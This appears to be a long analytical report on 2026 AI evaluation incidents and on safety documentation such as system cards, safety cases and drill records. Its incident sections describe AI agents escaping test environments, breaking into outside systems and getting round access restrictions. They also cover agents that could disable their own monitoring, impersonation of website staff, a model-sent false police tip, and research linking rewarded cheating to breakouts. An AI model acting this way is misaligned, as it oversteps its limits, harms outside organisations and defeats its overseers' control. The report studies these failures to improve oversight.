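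Hugging Face published its first post about the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its own agents were responsible, and announced this on 21 July. OpenAI says monitors that read the models' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but they weren't running during these evaluations. That estimate was made in hindsight, but if it is right, an alert might have prevented the breach, provided someone had acted on it.

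There may have been earlier signs. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports traces, dating back to at least 6 March, of AI agents using a public web security service to get around restrictions. The agents tried three times in May and June to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The researchers link at least some of this activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. Their evidence shows that an outsider could find such traces, but it does not show that OpenAI had seen them.

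### What the investigators could and couldn't establish

The investigators had only six days to investigate 1,200 agents, and they used AI agents running on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol to help with the analysis. MINT Research reports that the agents helping with the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and sounded too confident, and that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. A team that plans to have a model read its logs after an incident should therefore check a sample by hand.

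OpenAI also controlled the access. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The LessWrong commenter still objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States.

METR has since asked for deeper investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, where possible, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

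OpenAI's timeline begins on 7 May with a "training run" for an unreleased model, so Willison suspects that the agents were in training and not taking a test in the usual sense. Training involves running huge numbers of tasks in parallel, often before the model has learned much restraint. Willison, who admits to knowing little about how such training works in practice, thinks this could explain the lax monitoring. If the agents were in training, a company that monitors only its formal evaluations would miss a similar incident.

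### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, then used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight and against its own internal policies.

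Besides the Hugging Face incident, the complaint alleges that OpenAI agents got administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

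OpenAI rejects this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson says the lawsuit seems to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its contact with the Attorney General's office. California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question.

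OpenAI is right that it isn't alone, since Willison lists similar intrusions by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google during tests. But the incidents at Anthropic and Meta happened because someone had left an internet connection open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Other companies' failures are also no defense against the state's charge of poor oversight, which OpenAI's own statement about the monitors supports. That statement doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack, and the state still has to prove its allegations in court.

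OpenAI has made other changes since July besides rewriting its safety rules and adding a test for exceeding permissions. After its agents breached a system connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately and stop training if a model misuses the internet. Its chief strategy officer described the monitoring to the Australian parliament, in remarks that Willison quotes. OpenAI staff also reported security flaws to the maker of the software the agents had escaped through, and the notes for a later release credit them with reporting eight.

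The new monitoring covers training as well as evaluation, which matters if Willison is right about how the incident arose. However, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that it had found agents in use inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An agent shouldn't have permission to change its monitor or its logs.

### A false murder tip and other unintended actions

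Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

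The homicide tip to Philadelphia police is the best-known case. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched a description. The model left the name and contact fields empty. Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026) reports that the police received the message on 18 July and that it went to their spam folder.

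Anthropic found out about the false tip more than two months later, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip and two days before Anthropic published its own report.

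Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed earlier. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both views are reasonable. Anthropic is describing the harm that occurred, but the harm stayed small partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. If a detective had read the message and believed it, the police could have wasted a lot of work or suspected an innocent person in those 81 days.

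Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of what was minor. Willison quotes a New York Times passage, based on two people with knowledge of the incidents, which says the agents had submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

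### Why Anthropic's searches missed things

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) helps explain such delays. The company had expanded its monitoring of staff's coding agents, but it admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, and a sample will usually miss a rare event.

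Anthropic had already learned this from more serious incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. The search left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found among them a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

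The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The police tip had already happened, but Anthropic had not yet discovered it. The tip does not contradict the report, because Anthropic considers it less severe than a break-in. But a company's report that it "found no other incidents" covers only the kinds of incident it was searching for.

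### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic made most of its known changes in August, in response to the break-ins. It paused outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. It also built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

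Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Keep the environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that face an impossible task often look for another way through.
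- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as facts about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as they happen, and end the run if it goes beyond its limits.

The wording of limits matters because, in the earlier break-ins, testers had falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. When Claude encountered real systems, it could treat them as part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet, by contrast, still applies if the model discovers a connection.

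Anthropic also looked for causes in training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour. It doesn't show how much cheating in training contributed to the real incidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim it was the only cause.

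Anthropic had tried to remove such environments in the spring. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for repair. But some flawed ones stayed in use too long because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

After the October findings, Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access for models under test, IANS reports. The company also says it now aims to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often, in addition to system cards and the risk reports it issues every three to six months. This should shorten the time between the company finding an incident and the public learning of it.

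### Agents on Epoch AI's website

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 that involved Trajectory Labs. The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They probed the site, attempted exploits and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data.

That outcome is reassuring about privacy but doesn't mean the events were harmless. A website's owner has to investigate an attack to find out that it failed, and anyone who receives a message from an impersonator may act on it.

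Anthropic's rules for partners apply in full to cybersecurity evaluations, where testers expect a model to attack things. Testers measuring ordinary behaviour may not expect an attack, so they may take fewer precautions. They may also have a reason to use live websites, since a model that recognises an artificial setting may behave differently, but a faithful copy of the site would be safer. Testers should base containment on what an agent can reach, whatever the type of test.

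These events also happened at least a month after Anthropic published its advice and more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, so publicity was not enough to prevent another case.

### Why some failures took months to find

OpenAI's tests missed the fault in GPT-4o, and customers then found it in the released product. At Hugging Face and Epoch AI, the evaluation itself brought the agents into contact with outsiders. Better test questions might have caught the GPT-4o fault, but they would have done little to protect Hugging Face. That required OpenAI to contain and monitor its agents during the test.

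The failures that people could see were discovered soonest. Users reacted to the sycophantic model within days, while OpenAI's staff were looking for problems. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its own systems. The police tip was in a spam folder, so nobody complained about it, and Anthropic could find it only by looking through its own records.

The options for repair also differed. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o for everyone, although it couldn't take back advice that people had already followed. OpenAI had no comparable fix for the break-in. Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had touched and secure its systems, initially at its own expense.

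### What four cases cannot show about frequency

These four incidents are not a random sample, because somebody had to find and publish each one, and companies have different rules about publishing. Google learned in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. It disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Willison. Google's reasons for the delay were that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Under such a rule, outsiders would not hear about many near-misses.

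Published cases also leave out failures that preparedness prevented, because there may be nothing to report if a monitor stops an agent in its first minute. This makes preparedness look worse than it is, although failures that nobody has found have the opposite effect.

Two organisations have given the number of test runs behind their incidents. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July, agents went beyond the limits in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, which is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's rate.

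The two figures measure different things. Anthropic searched a large collection of past tests and counted only runs that led to unauthorised access. The institute counted any action outside the limits, on two difficult tasks for which it had deliberately given the agents internet access. Most of its cases also came from one long line of activity by a single agent, so the 10 runs are weaker evidence than 10 independent failures would be. Claude Mythos 5 produced nine of the 10 in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other in 35.

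Neither figure is a failure rate for AI agents in general. The more than 80 losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI are even harder to interpret without knowing how many test runs they came from. That many in a thousand runs would suggest that OpenAI loses control routinely, but in a hundred million runs they would be very rare.

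## Documenting the work: system cards, safety cases and records

In August, Anthropic found a break-in from January 2026 because it still had the transcripts. Such evidence exists only if someone sets up the recording beforehand. Samwald and colleagues give the same reason for the documentation duties in the EU's Code of Practice, noting that by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, the information that would explain it may be scattered or overwritten.

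The three practices produce different documents, and none can replace another. Readers of an excellent system card for the model inside the shop's chatbot can learn how often the model refuses harmful requests, but not whether the lookup tool checks who is logged in, because the laboratory that published the card has never seen that tool. The software company's test report can show whether the tool makes that check, but it can't show whether anyone answers the phone on a Saturday night.

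A system card can also come too late to inform others about risks from a developer's internal use of a model before release. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code therefore require separate risk reports on how developers use their own models.

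### What a reader needs from a system card

Imagine a system card with this sentence: "The model solved 31% of our simulated break-ins, which is below our threshold." Now compare a fuller version:

> We tested the released snapshot, dated 14 October, after training away its refusals and turning off all filters. We gave it a command line, a browser and two million tokens per attempt, and used the best of three scaffolds. It made one attempt at each of 100 break-ins, and a program checked whether it had copied the hidden file. It succeeded in 31 (95% interval: 23% to 41%). Before testing, we decided that fewer than 10 successes would rule out the ability and more than 40 would confirm it.

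The fuller version changes the conclusion. It shows that a score of 31 falls in the range where the developer should call in experts and that the upper end of the interval is above 40, which readers could not have learned from the short version.

| Item | What the developer should state | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact snapshot, and whether it is the one on sale | Whether the result applies to the released model |
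| Safeguards | Which were on, and any attempts to get around them | Whether a low score means inability or refusal |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, scaffold, computation and number of attempts | Whether an attacker who tried harder would do better |
| Sample size | The number of tasks and runs, and how the developer chose any subset | Whether chance could explain the result |
| Grader | Who or what graded the answers, and how often a second grader agreed | How many of the recorded successes and failures are real |
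| Threshold | Which scores would rule the ability in or out, and when the developer set them | Whether the developer fitted the threshold to the result |
| Uncertainty | An interval and its confidence level | How close the true value may be to the threshold |

All of these items appear in STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

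Some less obvious criteria are among the most useful. Developers should publish an example question with a sample answer, because a score on a secret test means little to readers who can't tell how hard the questions are. They should also state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what they meant.

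Everything has to be in one document, so a human baseline published elsewhere doesn't count unless the developer repeats it. Developers may leave out dangerous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

Early system cards fell well short of this. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. At least one report partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, but none satisfied the other seven. No developer gave an example question or full details of elicitation, or said what result would have overturned its conclusion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had helped write STREAM, but they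 let the companies comment on their judgements.

One example shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran it in a harder format that requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but few readers would have guessed that it could hide an improvement. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice.

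McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply with STREAM even if the evaluation it describes is highly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to discover the flaws. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system that scores how completely developers report their results, warns of a related danger, "safetywashing", in which developers present a high score for documentation as if it were a score for the quality of the testing. Reviewers can use a standard like STREAM to check whether a report has enough information to judge a test, but they still have to judge the test.

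### The Framework and the Model Report

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice write two further documents. The Safety and Security Framework is the company's policy for managing large-scale risks, and a Model Report shows how the company applied that policy to one model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens the Framework to existing frontier safety policies and the Model Report to a model card. When the European Commission enforces the AI Act against a signatory, it focuses on whether the developer follows the Code.

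In the Framework, the developer sets out levels of risk, the safeguards it would need at each level, and when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far. The developer must review the Framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market. The review must list any times the developer failed to follow the Framework and explain why, and a reviewer who can get only one internal document should ask for this list.

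A Framework by itself is weak evidence. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for an imaginary developer, and METR put an August 2025 version in the public domain. This helps small companies, but it also lets anyone quickly produce a Framework that looks respectable.

The Model Report is harder to produce without doing the safety work, because the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. The developer must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers fully elicit the model's abilities. It must include any available reports from independent evaluators, or justify not having used such an evaluator.

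The developer also has to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Because the samples are random, the developer can't pick flattering ones. But if a grader had made mistakes in 10% of the runs, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of those mistakes (1 − 0.9⁵).

The AI Office normally receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market. It can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and hands over an interim report. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

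Both documents concern models, so neither is evidence that a product built on a signatory's model is safe.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

For a complete product, the corresponding document is a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain the usual structure:

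- A claim is a statement about a particular thing that is either true or false.
- Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a log.
- An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim.

People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The reader has to guess why those tests would be sufficient.

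The shop could build a small safety case for the claim that, in configuration 7, the chatbot never gives a customer someone else's address unless that customer supplied it. The argument has four steps.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The model can reveal only addresses in its current input, because nobody trained it on the shop's orders and it keeps nothing between conversations. | The supplier's written statement, the scaffold's settings, and 200 tests that switch customers partway through |
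| 2. Apart from what the customer types, addresses reach that input only through the lookup tool. | Logs of every model input in 1,000 test conversations |
| 3. The lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders. | A review of the tool's code, and 3,000 attempts to fetch a stranger's order, all blocked |
| 4. An order contains no address that the customer didn't supply. | None |

If all four steps are true, the claim follows. The code review provides most of the support for step 3, because by the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 blocked attempts alone would not rule out a success rate of one in 1,000.

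Step 4 is false, although it looks too obvious to check. When nobody is at home, the courier writes a note such as "Left with Mr Khan, 14 Elm Road", and the lookup tool returns the note with the customer's order. The 3,000 attempts could not have revealed this leak because they were all requests for a stranger's order. It did not appear in the 1,000 logged conversations either, because the invented orders in the test database had no courier notes.

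In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason a claim or argument might fail. Here the shop can remove the notes from the tool's output and rerun the ordinary cases, since some customers need to know where their parcel is. It could also narrow the claim to exclude neighbours, which would be honest but wouldn't help Mr Khan. Writing down step 4 gave someone a chance to ask what was in the orders.

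### A safety case for a coding agent

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) built a much larger safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp. It makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent to write some of the robots' software. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5, an old model. Barrett and colleagues chose it because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it.

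RobotCorp couldn't simply adopt that case, because Google DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model. RobotCorp therefore assures "the configured instance, and not the model". Its case covers the model together with RobotCorp's scaffold and permissions, the checks on the agent's code and the physical limits on the robots.

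If anyone changes the model version, scaffold or permissions, the agent may no longer add code to the product and may only propose changes until the company has tested it again. This rule depends on RobotCorp noticing the change, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that suppliers may update a model without notice.

The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of more than $10 million. Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance among the possible causes:

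| Cause of harm | Share of the allowance | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues an aim of its own | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed |

Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through the agent's direct actions on RobotCorp's computers. The draft allots the entire 1 in 40,000 to harm through code, which leaves nothing for direct actions. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet decided how to divide this allowance. Such an error is much easier to find when a safety case states its numbers than when it says only that the risks are low.

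The code has to pass several checks before it enters the product, including one in which a group of tools looks for harmful changes. Barrett and colleagues explicitly assume that these tools work differently from one another because RobotCorp chose them for that reason. If the tools all miss the same faults, the group catches no more than one tool would. To test this assumption, RobotCorp would have to measure how much the tools' misses overlap, and that evidence doesn't exist yet.

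The case therefore doesn't conclude that the agent is safe to deploy. During the trial, the team changed the question to whether RobotCorp should pay to build the missing controls and gather the evidence. The team also wants model developers to tell customers the conditions for safe use and the known ways the model fails, as suppliers of other safety-critical parts do.

### Cases written to persuade

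The people who write a safety case usually want to release the product. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They discuss two critics of safety cases for AI. Greenblatt thinks that writing them harms developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing.

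Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms describe safety cases done badly. In established industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A developer that starts its case after training a model can argue little more than that nobody has found a problem.

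This is a good account of what a safety case should be, but it doesn't help a reader tell a good case from one that merely approves a decision already made. Earlier versions of the case can help. If writing it never led anyone to change the product, delay the launch or narrow a claim, the case was probably a formality. The RobotCorp team changed both its controls and its decision, and it lists 18 defeaters, nearly all unresolved. But the company is fictional, so the team had no real launch deadline.

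Another proposal is for someone to write an opposing "risk case" arguing that the system is too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither objection shows that a second team would fail to find faults. In the shop example, someone looking for a leak might have thought of the courier's notes sooner.

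Another problem is that a model can now write a coherent safety case that nobody in the company understands. Barrett and colleagues propose testing the person who makes the decision and have designed the tests. The person would have to explain the case without AI help, predict what would happen if part of the system changed, and find the flaw in a plausible but faulty argument. The person would also record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so it isn't clear how well they work.

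### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case involves both how often the product fails and how sure anyone can be that the argument is right. Both are hard to establish when the target is strict. RobotCorp's target allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm in a three-month period. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that target by testing alone would take about 30,000 such periods without unacceptable harm, or 7,500 years of operation, so RobotCorp has to rely on arguments about its controls. Barrett and colleagues concede that they have neither derived the target nor assessed their confidence in meeting it.

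Combining the shop's confidence in each step doesn't solve the problem. If the shop were 95% sure of each of its four steps, it could be anywhere from 80% to 95% sure that all four were true, depending on how much the doubts overlapped. The 95% would also be a guess, and the shop would probably have said 99% for step 4 before anyone thought of the courier's notes.

Barrett and colleagues address this problem with a method called Assurance 2.0. Safety case writers must justify every step well enough for a reviewer to accept it as true, and they list the remaining doubts separately for the decision-maker to consider. This avoids false precision, although deciding what is "well enough" also takes judgement. A reviewer can dispute a written doubt about courier notes more easily than an unexplained "95% confident".

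Developers can sometimes make a comparative claim instead, such as that the product is no worse than the process it replaces. Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe this approach for tasks with no agreed set of right answers. Its weakness, they note, is that the older process may never have been certified. A CV sorter that is no more biased than the previous recruiters could still be unacceptably biased.

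### Records of preparedness

A response plan is evidence only that someone wrote a plan. Records are better evidence of preparedness if an organisation can't honestly produce them without having done the work.

| Record | What it should contain | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Drill report | The date, scenario and people involved, the time of each step, and what went wrong | Compare the times with that night's phone and login records |
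| Shutdown test | What someone switched off, in which configuration, how long it took and what kept running | Ask the engineer on call to repeat it |
| Detection times | When each real or planted failure began, when the alarm sounded and when a person responded | Look for planted failures that the monitor missed |
| Near-miss log | What almost happened, what prevented it and what changed afterwards | Compare it with the tools' own logs of blocked requests |
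| After-action report | A timeline, the cause, and repairs with owners and deadlines | Choose one repair and look for it in the product |

If a missing login held up the shop's Saturday drill for forty minutes, the report should record the delay, and the next report should show whether it has shrunk. A series of drill reports with no problems suggests that the drills are too easy or that someone is leaving problems out.

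An empty near-miss log is just as ambiguous, because there may have been no near-misses or nobody may have recorded them. If the lookup tool's log shows 60 blocked requests for other customers' orders in a month and the near-miss log has no entries, staff aren't recording near-misses. Managers can cause this by holding a high number of near-misses against a team, since staff will then stop recording them.

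Times recorded by machines are better evidence than times people remember, provided that the staff under review can't edit them. Companies also have to keep the records long enough, which under the Code means at least five years for a developer's documentation of a serious incident. Developers must record when the incident started and ended, who suffered harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and how they responded. They must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and note related patterns such as near-misses. The shop isn't subject to the Code, but it could use the same list for its after-action reports.

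### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Suppliers often answer questions about safety with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, management reviews and a process for correcting problems. A certificate means an outside certification body has audited the organisation's AI management system and found that it meets the standard.

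The certificate does not mean that the auditors tested a model or a product. The standard sets no maximum leak rate and lists no dangerous abilities that a model must lack. A company with careful procedures can meet the standard even if its chatbot still gives out Mr Khan's address. The certificate also does not prove compliance with the AI Act.

A buyer should read the certificate's scope before relying on the certificate. A company can get certification for the department that makes its recruitment software but not for the one that makes its chatbot. The buyer should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls that the company uses and explains why it left out any others. A company that describes itself on its website as "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" may not have been certified or even have implemented the standard.

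Within its scope, a certificate is modest evidence about organisational preparedness, because the auditors will have reviewed procedures and a sample of records, but it can't show that the chatbot's off switch currently works.

### Strong evidence, weak evidence and substitutes

The substitutes in the last column may be perfectly good documents. They answer a different question from the one the reviewer asked.

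| Practice | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | Common substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | A report with all seven items a reader needs, thresholds dated before the test, and randomly chosen transcripts | A score with no model version, safeguards or interval | A place in a benchmark ranking; a published safety framework; the system card of an earlier model |
| System evaluation | A safety case for the configuration now in use, with its open doubts listed and test logs for each step | A pass rate for an unnamed configuration; a case written after the decision to launch | The supplier's system card; a product demonstration; an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
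| Safety preparedness | Drill reports and shutdown tests with machine-recorded times, and repairs that a reviewer can find in the product | A plan that nobody has rehearsed; an empty near-miss log | Good test results; a list of safety staff; a statement that the company has had no incidents |

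## Checking an organisation's claims from outside

A regulator, auditor, customer or journalist who has an organisation's documents still has to decide whether to believe them. An outsider can read the documents closely, test the product, inspect the organisation's internal operations or, with legal authority, demand its records.

| Kind of check | Access needed | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
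|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published documents | None | Whether the claims are specific, consistent and backed by evidence | Whether the tests happened as described |
| Testing through the public interface | A customer account | How the released model or product behaves now | What the model can do with its safeguards off, or how the company would handle a failure |
| Auditing with inside access | The company's permission | How unreleased models behave, what the logs contain, and whether monitors and stop controls work | Anything the company keeps out of the auditors' sight |
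| Legal demand | Statutory authority | What the company's own records contain | Anything that nobody recorded |

An outside test can rank models differently from the company's own. In the OpenAI test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra kept within its permissions far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol in simulated hacking exercises, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before Astra's release. AISI had switched off the filters that block unauthorised hacking, which an ordinary customer can't do. The scenarios differed, so neither result refutes the other, but someone who had read only OpenAI's figures would have expected the newer model to be safer.

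### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers can achieve a lot by close reading, without special access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the same published safety case that the RobotCorp exercise started from. In that safety case, Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, because a scheming model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests indicate that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

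The six reviewers worked from the published case, the company's safety framework and the model card. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the project for three months, for a combined total of four person-months. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, then mapped the ways the model could cause harm, checked each step of the argument and wrote three cases against it.

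They could not find a clear description of the system the case was about. "AI model" might mean the trained network alone, or the network with its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. This matters because a scaffold can greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers, as in the chemistry tests described earlier. Without knowing which system Google DeepMind was vouching for, a reviewer can't tell whether its tests examined the right system.

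The case is just as vague about the setting. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Gmail. A mistake in a company-wide deployment could affect far more people.

Several other things were missing:

- The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.
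- The case doesn't define "severe harm". The reviewers chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
- It has no expiry conditions, although developers are actively improving some of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on.
- It lists reasons the argument might fail but doesn't explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.
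- Google DeepMind published no hazard analysis or safety requirements with it.

The reviewers also disputed the evidence, judging that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claims about real deployment.

One step in the argument is that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital set off 45 minutes of runaway orders, which cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change got past ordinary controls without any stealth.

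The CrowdStrike example is strong, since estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The premise still fails even though both incidents were accidents and the case was about deliberate sabotage, because if one careless change can do this much damage, a malicious one could too.

One of the three opposing cases directly concerns preparedness. Barrett and colleagues argue that product tests can't justify deploying something this dangerous without evidence about the organisation too. Reviewers would need to know that the company controls changes to the model, that nobody (including the model) has tampered with the test software, and that someone has the authority to stop a deployment despite commercial pressure.

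### What the reviewers want from developers

The reviewers ask developers to state which decision the case supports, which version and setting it covers, where the argument is weakest and what would make it invalid. They also want representative logs, examples of failures or near-misses, and evidence that the controls were in use. If a developer has to keep evidence secret, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access, because otherwise readers can't tell withheld evidence from a gap in the argument.

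Reviewers should also analyse the hazards themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that it doesn't limit what they look for. They should expect several rounds of review. With closer contact with the developer, this team could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing descriptions and avoided much of the work of reconstructing them.

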